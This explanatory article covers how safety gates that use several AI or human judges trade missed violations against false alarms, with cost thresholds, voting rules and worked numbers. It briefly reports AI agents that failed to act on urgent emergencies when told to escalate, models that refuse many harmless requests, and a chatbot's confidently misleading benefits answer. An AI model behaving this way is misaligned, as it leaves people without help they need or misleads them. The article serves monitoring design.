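# Combining split verdicts in AI safety screening, and when missed violations outweigh false alarms

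## What are the two ways a safety gate can fail?

A safety gate checks a chatbot's answer, an action that a software agent is about to take, or a whole AI system before release, and passes, blocks or refers it on safety grounds. The decision is based on the verdicts of one or more judges, which can be AI models, trained classifiers or people. A judge flags an item when it concludes that the item contains a violation. Operators often use several judges because any single one makes mistakes. When the judges disagree, as they often do, the operator needs a rule for turning the split verdict into one decision. The gate can fail by passing a real violation or by flagging something harmless. Rules that catch more violations generally flag more harmless items too, so the choice of rule depends on how often each failure would happen and how much it would matter.

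In May 2026, GOV.UK Chat, the British government's chatbot, gave an answer that could easily divide a panel of judges. The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), which publishes tax guidance, posed as someone with a £33,000 pension and asked whether they had to repay the winter fuel payment, a state contribution to heating bills. According to LITRG's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026), the reply was a confident no. That is correct for someone with no other income. But the charge that recovers the payment applies when total taxable income is above £35,000, so a pensioner with another £3,000 in rental income would owe the money. Further down, the answer did include a suggestion to check income against the threshold and a link to the right guidance.

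Suppose three judges review that answer before it is sent. The first compares it with the official guidance, finds nothing false in it for a person who lives on the pension alone, and passes it. The second notices the caveat lower down and also passes it. The third expects many people to stop reading after the first line, and flags it. None of them has misread anything. The pensioner gets no reply if one flag is enough to block an answer, but under majority rule gets a reply that may cost them money.

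Other answers should not divide competent judges. The Open Data Institute, a British research organisation, found that the AI model GPT-OSS-20B wrongly described Guardian's Allowance as only for guardians of a child who has died, when the benefit is for people bringing up a child whose parents have died.

### Outputs, releases and labels

GOV.UK Chat already has a gate on single outputs. *GOV.UK Chat*, a transparency record from the UK's technology department (DSIT), explains that a language model checks each draft answer and that the user sees the answer only if it passes. *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails*, the developers' technical notes, explains that the checking model receives a set of rules and returns either an all-clear or the numbers of the rules that the answer broke. The rules cover areas including personal data, advice on anything illegal and political rhetoric. The winter fuel answer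 reached the testers, so the gate presumably passed it, and it broke none of the rules just named. Whether that pass counts as a failure depends on what the operator has defined as a violation, and an error rate means little without that definition.

A release gate passes or blocks the system as a whole. *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (Government Digital Service, 2026) reports that before GOV.UK Chat launched in May 2026, its makers ran pilots and worked with the AI Security Institute, a government body, to test its resistance to misuse and other risks. They also observed a soft launch in March, in which more than 7,800 people asked over 15,000 questions. A mistake at a release gate can affect every conversation, not just one as at an output gate. A release gate is also used only once or a few times, so an operator can't estimate its error rates by counting outcomes over thousands of cases, as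 they can for an output gate.

In a benchmark, a judge's verdict becomes a label that counts towards a score and doesn't block anything. *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) tests chatbots on 22,066 question-and-answer pairs generated from the British government's website, covering benefits, tax and other public services. A small AI model splits each chatbot's answer into separate claims and labels each one as supported by the expected answer or not. Errors in both directions partly cancel out in an average, but a judge that is consistently too strict or too lenient shifts the score. Judges do have such biases, and in *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), three AI judges differed widely on the same assertions. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 63.5% of them, GPT-5.4 passed 53.6% and Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 41.7%. The benchmark uses the majority verdict as its label.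 A score built from such labels may later inform a release decision, so a labelling error can still affect the public.

### Counting misses and false alarms

Consider a gate on single outputs that handles 10,000 chatbot answers, of which 100 contain a violation. Three judges review every answer. Each judge flags 80% of the violations and 5% of the safe answers. These are round numbers for easy arithmetic and not measurements of any real system. If the operator relied on just one of the three, the verdicts would fall out like this:

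| | Answer contains a violation | Answer is safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flags it | 80 caught | 495 false alarms | 575 |
| Judge passes it | 20 misses | 9,405 rightly passed | 9,425 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

A miss, or false negative, is a real violation that the gate passes. A false alarm, or false positive, is a safe item that the gate flags. One judge alone produces 20 misses and 495 false alarms. Recall, which doctors call sensitivity, is the share of real violations that the judge flags, here 80 out of 100, or 0.80. The false-alarm rate is the share of safe items that the judge flags, here 495 out of 9,900, or 0.05. Medical papers usually report one minus this rate, called specificity. Precision is the share of flagged items that are real violations, here 80 out of 575, or about 14%. The base rate is the share of all items that contain a violation, here 1%.

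The false-alarm rate is different from the share of flags that are wrong, though the two are easy to confuse. In the table, the false-alarm rate is 5%, but 495 of the 575 flags are wrong, about 86%, because the judge has 9,900 chances to raise a false alarm and only 100 to catch a violation. Recall and the false-alarm rate each depend on a single column of the table, so they don't change with the base rate, provided the items get no harder or easier to judge. Precision, the share of flags that are correct, depends on both columns, so it does change with the base rate.

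The three judges have the same rates but can give different verdicts. Each misses 20 violations, and how well a vote can work depends heavily on how much those three sets overlap.

Base rates vary with the traffic and with what counts as a violation. About 7.2% of the data behind *TWGuard* (2026), a safety filter for Taiwanese users, was unsafe. LITRG reports that the government's own testing found GOV.UK Chat 90% accurate across all topics. If every inaccurate answer counted as a violation, the base rate would be around 10%. A base rate of 1% is more plausible for a gate that looks only for seriously harmful answers.

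The meaning of "positive" also varies between papers. In work on safety filters, it is usually the violation. In *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for such filters, a high false positive rate therefore means that the filter blocks a lot of safe content, and a high false negative rate means that unsafe content reaches users. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) instead call valid feedback the positive in *Beyond Consensus*, where they had 14 AI models check feedback on school pupils' computer programs. A false positive in their paper is a judge's approval of bad feedback, which is a miss. Their true negative rate is recall, and their true positive rate is one minus the false-alarm rate. They report true positive rates mostly above 96% and true negative rates mostly below 25%, which correspond to false-alarm rates mostly below 4% and recall mostly below 25%. Judges with such rates rarely flag valid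 feedback but miss more than three quarters of bad feedback. Jain and colleagues also use "precision" for the share of a model's feedback that is valid. This is one minus the base rate of bad feedback, and it doesn't show whether to trust a flag.

### Why accuracy misleads

Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are correct. The judge in the table is right about 80 violations and 9,405 safe answers, so its accuracy is 94.85%. A gate that never flags anything is right about all 9,900 safe answers and wrong about all 100 violations, so its accuracy is 99%. The operator would therefore get higher accuracy by switching the judge off. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) makes the same point about rare events in general, noting that a model can reach 99% accuracy without detecting a single rare event.

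The judge is more accurate than a gate that never flags only when violations are common enough. If b is the base rate, r the recall and f the false-alarm rate, the judge is right about a share br + (1 − b)(1 − f) of all items, and the gate that never flags is right about a share 1 − b. The judge therefore scores higher when it catches more violations than it raises false alarms, or br > (1 − b)f. With a recall of 0.80 and a false-alarm rate of 0.05, this requires a base rate above 5.9%. At the 7.2% in the Taiwanese data, the judge would score 93.9% and the gate that never flags 92.8%. The judge would catch four violations in five but score only about one percentage point higher, because accuracy counts a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, which is usually a poor assumption for a safety gate.

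The same thing happens with real models. In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had seven models predict whether an AI agent's steps would break safety rules, using recorded runs of digital office work and simulated household tasks. Models with fairly high accuracy often had low recall, because when most steps are harmless, a model can score well by calling them harmless. Some less accurate models had steadier recall as they predicted further ahead. An operator who picked the most accurate model could therefore end up with one that misses more violations.

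### Screening and final decisions

The effect of an error also depends on what follows a flag. In screening, a flag only selects a case for a closer look. After a suspicious mammogram, for example, a clinic calls the woman back for more tests rather than starting treatment. In a final decision, the flag determines the outcome. GOV.UK Chat uses both. Its output gate withholds an answer that fails the check. Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes live monitoring that picks out possible safety and quality problems for people to review.

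Suppose a careful reviewer reads all 575 flagged answers in the example and judges every one correctly. The 495 false alarms then cause some delay and a good deal of reading, but the safe answers go out. The 20 misses remain, because nobody rereads an answer that the judge has passed. Since review can correct only the false alarms, there is good reason to give a screening stage high recall, even if it raises many of them. Without the reviewer, 495 people with harmless questions get no answer.

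Someone may still catch a violation after the gate misses it, but an operator should not count on that. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) gave 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles non-profits a 45-question test on the rules of SNAP, the American food-benefit programme. Some worked unaided, and others saw suggestions the researchers had written to look like a chatbot's. On the questions that unaided caseworkers answered best, a wrong suggestion cut accuracy by two thirds. The researchers had asked participants not to look anything up, so caseworkers might do better at work. But the participants had four years' experience on average, and most members of the public who consult a benefits chatbot know the rules less well.

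The developers of GOV.UK Chat weighed the two errors early on. Their July 2024 design record, *Output guardrails* (2024), calls for particular attention to false alarms, because these would restrict what the chatbot could do for people. It accepts that the check would miss some inappropriate messages, since this was tolerable in a closed pilot. The chatbot is now open to everyone who uses the GOV.UK app, and benefits are among the subjects people ask about most, so the original reason for tolerating misses no longer applies.

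## When does a missed violation cost more than a false alarm?

The developers of GOV.UK Chat compared the two errors in words. An operator who can estimate what each error costs can also compare them in numbers. Suppose the operator estimates that an answer has probability p of containing a violation. Let C_miss be the cost of passing a violation and C_FA the cost of flagging a safe answer. Passing the answer does harm only if it contains a violation, so the expected cost of passing it is p × C_miss. Flagging it does harm only if it is safe, so the expected cost of flagging it is (1 − p) × C_FA. Flagging is cheaper when p × C_miss is greater than (1 − p) × C_FA, which rearranges to

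p > C_FA / (C_FA + C_miss).

The right-hand side is the threshold. It is 50% if the two errors are equally bad, 10% if a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, and 1 / (1 + 99), or 1%, if a miss is 99 times as bad. With a 1% threshold, the gate should flag even an answer that is 98% likely to be safe.

The general rule, set out in Elkan's *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001), is to choose the verdict with the lowest expected cost, even if another verdict is more likely to be true. For example, a bank may refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate. In Elkan's illustration, approving a fraudulent payment loses the bank the full amount, and approving a legitimate one earns it 2%. Refusing a legitimate payment costs the bank $20 because it annoys the customer, while refusing a fraudulent one is worth $20. With those figures, the bank should refuse a $100 payment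 once the chance of fraud passes about 15%, but a $1,000 payment once it passes about 4%. A chatbot's operator could likewise set a lower threshold for answers about pensions than for answers about office opening hours.

Only the ratio of the two costs affects the threshold, so the operator doesn't need to express them in money. But each cost has to be the difference between flagging and passing the same item. Elkan warns that people often measure costs from different baselines without noticing. Suppose a harmful answer does 100 units of damage. If the operator counts each miss as a loss of 100 and each catch as a gain of 100, they count the same damage twice and double the ratio.

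When weighing a miss, we should also count only the harm that a flag would have prevented. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) gives the example of a heart drug that carries a 1% risk of a side-effect as bad as a heart attack. If the drug prevents one heart attack in ten, it is worth taking when the risk of an attack is at least 10%. If it prevents one in five, it is worth taking when the risk is at least 5%. By the same reasoning, the threshold for flagging dangerous instructions should be higher when anyone can find them with a web search, because blocking them prevents less harm.

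The formula also works only if the probabilities are about right. Vickers and colleagues imagine dividing every prediction of a cancer model by ten. The model would still rank patients in the correct order, but a man with a 40% risk would hear that his risk was 4% and might decline a biopsy he needed. If nobody can estimate the probability, the formula can't be used.

The amount of testing needed before release depends on how much worse it is to release an unsafe model than to delay an acceptable one. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compares an unsafe model, which produces harmful output on 1% of test prompts, with an acceptable one that does so half as often. Suppose the two are equally likely at the start, and releasing the unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as delaying the acceptable one. The developer then needs 915 tests in a row without harmful output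 before release is the better choice. If the unsafe model's rate is 0.1%, and the acceptable model's is still half that, the number rises to 9,204, because a clean test is weaker evidence when harm is rare. The ratio of 100 has less effect than the harm rate. Cutting it to 10 still leaves 458 tests at a harm rate of 1%. These figures assume that the tests are roughly independent and resemble real use.

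### Do misses usually cost more?

Research on safety screening often assumes that a missed violation is worse than a false alarm. *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (2026), which covers prompt and message screening, calls a miss a "critical failure" and a false alarm a "utility loss". The usual argument has four premises: the harm from a miss is irreversible, it falls on people who did not choose the risk, review can correct a false alarm, and misses stay unseen while false alarms draw complaints. All four hold for some gates, but each fails for others.

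Missing a violation can be worse than raising a false alarm when the harm is irreversible. If a chatbot helps someone make a poison, no later correction can bring back the victims. But many violations are less serious. A pensioner who wrongly expects to keep the winter fuel payment faces an unwelcome bill, a real harm that the government could put right. False alarms can also do irreversible harm. Yusuf, Aditi and Mazed (2026), in *SentryBench*, gave AI agents simulated emergency tools, such as one for dispatching response units, and tested whether they acted when they should. When told to escalate instead of acting if in doubt, two of the three models acted on none of the urgent emergencies. Without that instruction, the same two models had failed to act on 44% and 63% of them. These percentages come from only about nine emergencies per model, but the third model faced 40, and its failures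 rose from 37.5% to 65% with the instruction. Yusuf and colleagues call such a failure a miss, but when a gate that checks an agent's actions for violations stops a justified dispatch, the error is a false alarm, and someone could die as a result.

The premise about unchosen risk is plausible when a violation harms outsiders. The victim of an attack carried out with a chatbot's help never agreed to any terms of use. The premise is less persuasive when the same person bears both errors and chose neither, as with the pensioner. It also gives a reason to look closely at who sets the threshold. A company that loses customers through false alarms, but pays little for the harm its misses do to outsiders, has an incentive to set the threshold too high.

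Review can greatly reduce the harm a false alarm does. Suppose a miss does ten times as much harm as wrongly withholding a safe answer, which puts the threshold at about 9%. If a reviewer releases safe answers quickly enough to cut the harm of each false alarm to a tenth, the ratio rises to 100 and the threshold falls to about 1%. This requires a reviewer who is available in time, judges well and still pays attention after hundreds of false alarms. An ambulance sent after an hour's review, for example, may arrive too late to help. If nobody reviews the flags, the operator has to set the threshold using the full harm of withholding a safe answer.

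The visibility of an error mainly affects what the operator knows about it, rather than how much harm it does. Users can complain about a refusal but may never find out that a confident answer was wrong, so an operator who relies on complaints will underestimate misses and may relax the gate too far. The remedy is to estimate the number of misses, for example by checking a random sample of passed answers, rather than to treat each miss as worse. A hidden miss does more harm if it lets the same error continue for months. But false alarms can also stay hidden, because many users give up without complaining, and when an operator blocks the release of a whole model, nobody learns how it would have behaved in public.

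Even where a miss is much worse than a false alarm, a stricter system is worth using only if it catches more violations. *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) compares how often 21 language models refuse harmless requests with how often they comply with harmful ones, and reports almost no correlation (r = −0.032). Airavata refused 40.7% of harmless requests and complied with 11.7% of harmful ones, while Llama-3-8B refused 11.1% and complied with 0.3%. Lowering a single judge's threshold will still produce more flags and catch at least as many violations. But a high refusal rate on harmless requests is poor evidence that one model is safer than another, and an operator may be able to reduce both errors by changing models.

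### When false alarms cost more

Criminal courts try hardest to avoid the false alarm, which is convicting an innocent person. In the 1760s the English jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If a false alarm is ten times as bad as a miss, a court should convict only when the probability of guilt is above 10 / (10 + 1), or about 91%. Blackstone's remark can also describe the numbers of errors, with ten wrongful acquittals for every wrongful conviction. That is a different standard, because those numbers also depend on how many guilty people come to trial. Civil courts commonly decide on the balance of probabilities, a threshold of about 50%, which treats the two errors as roughly equally bad.

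In a criminal trial, the premises of the argument for caution mostly apply to the false alarm. Nobody can give back years in prison, the innocent defendant did not choose the risk, an appeal may fail, and a wrongful conviction can stay hidden for decades. A wrongful accusation of benefit fraud can do similar damage. So the premises are reasons to avoid whichever error has these features, which may be a missed violation or a false alarm depending on the case.

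Forensic face matching may have the same asymmetry, since a false match can lead the police to an innocent person, but the evidence for a particular ratio is thin. In *Does Head Pose Correction Improve Biometric Facial Recognition?*, Norman and Farid (2025) tested two recognition models on line-ups of six images, which included several close lookalikes. The better model ranked the right person first in 89.5% of line-ups and a lookalike first in the rest. Norman and Farid write that a false positive does far more harm than a false negative in forensic work, but they offer no data on those harms. They also use "positive" to mean a prediction that the match will fail, which leads the software to try to restore the image. Of 292 unnecessary restorations, 31 turned a correct match into a wrong one. The harm from an error in the match itself depends largely on what the police do next. A false match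 may waste a few hours if an investigator treats it as a lead and checks it, but an innocent person may go to jail if the police make an arrest based on it.

### Is the threshold a scientific question?

Measurements can show how often each error happens, but not how bad it is. In *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists have to make that ethical judgment as part of their work. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, he argued, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it must be depends on how serious a mistake would be. For example, we should want more confidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis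 inductive risk.

Richard Jeffrey, another philosopher, replied that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses. Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, imagines a batch of polio vaccine that is probably free of live virus. A doctor wants to give it to a child and a vet wants to give it to a pet monkey. The probability might be high enough for the monkey but too low for the child, so no single verdict on the batch can suit both. Always applying the strictest standard would be wrong for the monkey. Jeffrey concludes that the scientist should report the probability and let the doctor and the vet each decide.

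Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 95% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 95%, and that accepting it also requires judging whether the evidence is good enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists don't accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but conceded that this was one of the most serious objections to his view.

Heather Douglas's later argument, in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), seems to me harder to answer, because it concerns choices scientists make before they have any probability to report. She examines a 1978 study of whether dioxins, a group of toxic pollutants, cause liver cancer in rats. Pathologists examined the same slides in 1978, 1980 and 1990 and counted different numbers of tumours. The seven pathologists in the 1990 review, which the paper industry had requested, could not agree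 on how to classify some of the slides, so they decided those by majority vote. Calling every borderline slide harmless makes dioxins look safer and risks harm to public health, while calling every one cancerous risks needless costs for industry. Hiding which rats had received dioxin would not have solved the problem, because at higher doses the pathologists could see other liver damage on the slides. After the 1990 review, Maine relaxed its regulation of dioxins.

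Readers of such a study see the tumour counts but not the borderline decisions behind them, so they can't apply their own values to those decisions. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Katie Steele accepts that Rudner's critics were right about his original argument, but maintains that scientists who advise governments must, for practical reasons, make value judgements.

Jeffrey's proposal works well for a gate whose judges report reliable probabilities, because the operators of a children's app and of a tool for toxicologists can then use the same judge with different thresholds. If the judge only flags or passes, whoever built or prompted it has already chosen a threshold for both operators. Douglas's argument applies even to a judge that reports probabilities, because whoever labelled its training or test examples had to decide how to treat the borderline ones.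 An operator should therefore ask how those were labelled before relying on the probabilities.

### Putting a number on the ratio

People can often say how much risk they would tolerate, even if they may struggle to say how many times worse a miss is. Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, built a method on this. They assume that the probability of disease at which a patient would choose treatment shows how the patient weighs the two errors. Vickers and colleagues give the example of a doctor who would do no more than ten biopsies to find one dangerous prostate cancer. Nine of the ten biopsies are unnecessary, so the doctor treats a missed cancer as nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, and the threshold is 10%. Someone who can't name a figure can start from the extremes, since almost nobody would want a biopsy at a 1% risk or refuse one at 99%, and move inwards from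 both ends until they become unsure. A gate's operator could ask people how many safe answers they would withhold to stop one harmful one. If they say 99, the threshold is 1%.

Vickers and Elkin then use the threshold to calculate net benefit. If TP is the number of violations caught, FP the number of false alarms, n the number of items and t the threshold,

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t).

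Multiplying false alarms by t/(1 − t), where t is the threshold, converts them into the same unit as catches. At a threshold of 10%, the factor is 1/9, so nine false alarms cancel out one catch. The table applies this to the single judge from the previous section, which caught 80 of 100 violations among 10,000 answers and raised 495 false alarms. It shows the net number of violations caught, which is the number caught minus the false alarms multiplied by the factor.

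| One miss is as bad as | Threshold | Pass everything | Block what the judge flags | Block everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 false alarms | 20% | 0 | −44 | −2,375 |
| 9 false alarms | 10% | 0 | 25 | −1,000 |
| 99 false alarms | 1% | 0 | 75 | 0 |
| 999 false alarms | 0.1% | 0 | 80 | 90 |

The judge raises about 6.2 false alarms for each violation it catches, so using it is worthwhile only if a miss is more than about 6.2 times as bad as a false alarm, which is the break-even ratio. At a ratio of 4, the operator would do better without the judge. Blocking everything would catch the other 20 violations but raise 9,405 more false alarms, about 470 for each violation, so it is worthwhile only above a ratio of about 470.

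These break-even ratios are useful when people disagree about how bad a miss is. Suppose a charity for pensioners thinks a miss is 200 times as bad as a false alarm and a government department thinks it is 20 times as bad. Both ratios lie between 6.2 and 470, so both should want to block what the judge flags, and they don't need to settle their disagreement. Vickers and colleagues similarly advise recommending a model if it has the highest net benefit across the range of reasonable preferences. In their prostate example, a prediction model had a higher net benefit than the alternatives unless the threshold was below 2 or 3%. They consider such a low threshold hard to justify for a prostate biopsy, which is painful and can cause sepsis, but plausible for a skin biopsy.

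Other researchers report results for a range of ratios, so that readers can apply their own. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026), on allocating donor kidneys, uses seven ratios, which treat one error as anywhere from a tenth as bad as the other to nine times as bad. *A Parsimonious Machine Learning Model for Predicting Invasive Coronary Angiography Referral* gives the consequences per 1,000 heart patients at thresholds including 5%, 10% and 30%. Counts of people are probably easier to discuss than ratios, especially for those without statistical training.

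Suppose instead that the department thinks the two errors are equally bad and the charity thinks a miss is 99 times as bad. Their ratios now fall on opposite sides of 6.2, so the charity should want the judge and the department should not. Averaging won't settle this fairly, because the answer depends on what is averaged. The average of the two ratios is 50, which favours using the judge, but the average of the corresponding thresholds, 50% and 1%, is 25.5%, which implies a ratio of about 2.9 and favours not using it. *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers*, on screening for opioid misuse, instead adds up net benefit over a range of thresholds. This gives each option a single score, but the score depends on the range chosen, and the best-scoring option may still be bad for people at either end. If the services are separate, the operator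 can give each its own threshold, as Jeffrey's doctor and vet would. If they share a service, someone with the authority has to choose a ratio and should publish it, so that the people affected by the errors can challenge it.

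## How does each voting rule trade misses against false alarms?

An operator with several judges can make a gate stricter or more lenient without changing the judges, by changing how many flags it takes to block an answer. The any-flag rule blocks an answer if one judge flags it, majority rule if more than half do, and unanimity only if all do. A minority veto blocks the answer once a set number of judges, fewer than half, flag it. For example, Jain and colleagues let any four of their 14 AI judges reject a piece of feedback. On a panel of three, fewer than half means one judge, so a minority veto is the same as the any-flag rule.

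Unanimity to approve and unanimity to flag are opposite extremes that are easy to confuse. If every judge has to approve an answer before it goes out, a single flag stops it, so this is the any-flag rule. Under unanimity to flag, a single approval lets the answer out.

Some judges give a severity score instead of a verdict. Suppose three judges rate an answer 2, 3 and 7 out of 10, and the gate blocks anything that scores 5 or more. If the gate uses the most severe score, it blocks the answer, as the any-flag rule would if each judge flagged answers it scored 5 or more. Using the middle score is equivalent to majority rule, and using the lowest is equivalent to unanimity. Using the average isn't equivalent to any rule that counts flags. Here the average is 4, so the answer passes, but if the third judge had given a 10, the average would have been 5 and the gate would have blocked it. Using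 the most severe score gives the most influence to the harshest judge, even if that judge is harsh about everything.

### Three judges who err independently

The simplest case to calculate is a panel of equally good judges who err independently. This means that, among violations, knowing that one judge missed an answer says nothing about whether another will miss it, and that the same holds for false alarms among safe answers. If each of n judges flags an item with probability p, the probability that at least k of them flag it is

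P(at least k of n) = Σ C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to n,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i judges from n. Putting in a judge's recall r for p gives the recall of the whole panel, and putting in its false-alarm rate f gives the panel's false-alarm rate. Thomopoulos, Viswanathan and Bougoulias (1987), in *Optimal Decision Fusion in Multiple Sensor Systems*, use these formulas for panels of identical sensors. At the extremes they become very short. The any-flag rule misses a violation only if every judge does, with probability (1 − r)ⁿ, and it spares a safe answer only if every judge does, so its false-alarm rate is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. Unanimity has a recall of rⁿ and a false-alarm rate of fⁿ.

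In the running example, three judges review 10,000 answers, of which 100 contain a violation, and each judge has a recall of 0.80 and a false-alarm rate of 0.05. If they err independently, the rules give these results on average:

| Rule | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One judge alone | 20 | 495 |
| Any-flag | 0.8 | 1,412 |
| Majority | 10.4 | 72 |
| Unanimity | 48.8 | 1.2 |

Majority rule beats a single judge on both counts, because the other two judges usually outvote one judge's stray error. The choice among the three voting rules is harder, since each step towards strictness removes misses and adds false alarms. To see what each step buys, it helps to sort the answers by the number of flags they receive:

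| Flags | Violations | Safe answers | Share that are violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 8,488 | 0.01% |
| 1 | 9.6 | 1,340 | 0.7% |
| 2 | 38.4 | 70.5 | 35% |
| 3 | 51.2 | 1.2 | 98% |

Majority rule and the any-flag rule differ only on answers with exactly one flag. The any-flag rule blocks these too, which stops another 9.6 violations and 1,340 safe answers, or about 140 safe answers per violation. Switching from majority to any-flag is therefore worthwhile only if a miss is at least 140 times as bad as a false alarm. Switching from unanimity to majority blocks answers with exactly two flags as well. That stops 38.4 more violations but adds 70.5 false alarms, so it is worthwhile once a miss is about twice as bad as a false alarm.

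In the earlier example, the charity put the ratio at 200 and the government department put it at 20. At either ratio, a single judge was better than no gate, so the two organisations could agree. They can't agree on how to combine the verdicts of three judges, because the charity should want the any-flag rule and the department should want majority rule.

A lone flag is weak evidence of a violation. Only 0.7% of answers with one flag contain a violation, compared with 1% of all answers, because the two passes slightly outweigh the flag. Blocking these answers therefore makes sense only if the operator considers a miss much worse than a false alarm. This result depends on the judges' error rates. If each judge flagged 1% of safe answers instead of 5%, about 3% of answers with one flag would contain a violation, and the break-even ratio would be about 30.

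It also depends on the base rate. In general,

break-even ratio = (1 − b)/b × (rise in false-alarm rate) / (rise in recall).

Moving from majority to any-flag raises the false-alarm rate by 13.5 percentage points and recall by 9.6, whatever the base rate. The break-even ratio, however, is about 13 at a base rate of 10%, 140 at 1%, and about 1,400 at 0.1%. The any-flag rule may therefore suit a stream of risky requests but not ordinary traffic.

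For the same reason, weighing the two error rates equally gives a single miss more weight than a single false alarm when violations are rare. In *Collective deterrence as a classification problem*, Aambø (2026) asks how four allied states should vote on whether to retaliate against an apparent attack, when they may fail to respond to a real one or respond to a false one. Aambø scores each rule by the rate of justified retaliation minus the rate of mistaken retaliation, and concludes that a majority threshold is usually best. Majority rule also scores best on the running example. But because that example has 99 safe answers for every violation, the score counts one miss as heavily as 99 false alarms. Someone who thinks a miss is only as bad as one false alarm should prefer unanimity, and someone who thinks it is as bad as 200 should prefer the any-flag rule.

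Real classifiers show the same pattern. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) uses AI to identify members of the public among the speakers at city council meetings. Accepting a speaker if either of two classifiers did gave the highest recall (0.854), while requiring two to agree gave the highest precision (0.930). A majority vote of three gave the best balance of recall and precision, and was more accurate (87.7%) than any single classifier.

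The gap between the rules' results widens as the panel grows. With 14 independent judges of the same quality, the any-flag rule would raise about 5,070 false alarms, blocking more than half of all safe answers. A four-vote veto on the same panel would raise only about 41 and miss almost no violations. Most real panels would not do as well with the four-vote veto, because that result depends entirely on the judges making different mistakes.

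An operator also has to decide what happens when a judge returns no usable verdict. In the tests by Jain and colleagues, about 9.7% of verdicts were missing, often because a model's output did not fit the required format. A missing verdict counts as approval if the rule requires four judges to reject the feedback, but as a rejection if it requires ten to approve. If each judge in the running example failed to return a verdict at that rate, at random, treating missing verdicts as passes under the any-flag rule would raise the misses from 0.8 to about 2. Treating them as flags would instead raise the false alarms from 1,412 to about 3,650.

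But gaps are not always random. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) gave three reasoning models a limit of 16 tokens (the small units of text that models process), and none returned a valid score in 100 attempts. One of the three, o3, needed a limit about two and a half times as high for harmful prompts with attack text attached as for simple harmless prompts. With a tight limit, the gaps may therefore fall mainly on the dangerous items. Leong recommends treating an empty response as a monitor failure, not as a sign of safety.

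### When judges share their mistakes

Now suppose all three judges miss the same 10 of the 100 violations, perhaps because those violations are in a dialect that none of them handles well. Each judge still has an overall recall of 0.80, so it catches 80 of the other 90, and the judges err independently on those 90. The any-flag rule now misses about 10.1 violations on average, and majority rule misses about 13. The number of false alarms doesn't change.

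| Rule | Misses if independent | Misses with a shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Any-flag | 0.8 | 10.1 |
| Majority | 10.4 | 13.1 |
| Unanimity | 48.8 | 36.8 |

The any-flag rule loses the most because its only advantage is that one judge can catch what the others miss. Its misses rise more than twelvefold, although no judge has become worse. Switching to it from majority rule now stops only about 3 more violations for the same 1,340 extra false alarms, so the break-even ratio rises from 140 to about 450. Even the charity, whose ratio is 200, should now prefer majority rule. Unanimity improves because the violations outside the blind spot are now easier to catch on average, and all three judges catch more of the same ones.

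Adding more judges with the same blind spot would not bring the any-flag rule below 10 misses. Testing each judge separately would not reveal this problem, because recall would be 0.80 in both cases. An operator could see the difference only by checking how the judges' verdicts overlap on known violations.

Less extreme overlap can have the opposite effect on the choice of rule. Some violations are hard, but not impossible, for every judge to catch, and some safe answers look suspicious to every judge. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) models a jury of AI judges by giving each item its own probability of error, drawn from a beta distribution. A correlation ρ determines how much that probability varies from item to item, ranging from 0, where the judges are independent, to 1, where they always agree. If we apply the model separately to violations and safe answers in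 the running example, with ρ = 0.25 for both, the any-flag rule gives about 4 misses and 1,119 false alarms, while majority rule gives about 16 misses and 305 false alarms. The break-even ratio falls to about 71, half of what it was under independence.

The break-even ratio falls because correlated false alarms tend to land on the same safe answers. Fewer safe answers receive exactly one flag, about 815 instead of 1,340, and slightly more violations do. In the blind-spot example only the misses were correlated, so a stricter rule caught fewer additional violations but added the same number of false alarms. Correlation between judges therefore doesn't by itself determine whether a stricter or more lenient rule is better. An operator needs to know how often a lone flag is right, and can estimate this without a model by checking a random sample of the answers that received exactly one flag.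 If one in 50 contains a violation, the any-flag rule is worth using when a miss is more than 49 times as bad as a false alarm.

Some correlation between judges always reduces what a large panel can add. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) puts the value of nine AI judges at about two independent votes.

Even without knowing the correlation, an operator can put limits on an any-flag panel's false-alarm rate. The rate is at least that of the judge with the most false alarms, because all of that judge's false alarms still count. It is at most the sum of the judges' rates, which it reaches only if no two judges wrongly flag the same item. For the three judges in the example, the limits are 5% and 15%, or 495 and 1,485 false alarms. The figure for independent judges, 1,412, is close to the upper limit. The panel's misses can range from 0 to 20. In the worst case, the judges all miss the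 same 20 violations and never raise the same false alarm, so the panel produces three times as many false alarms as a single judge but catches no more violations.

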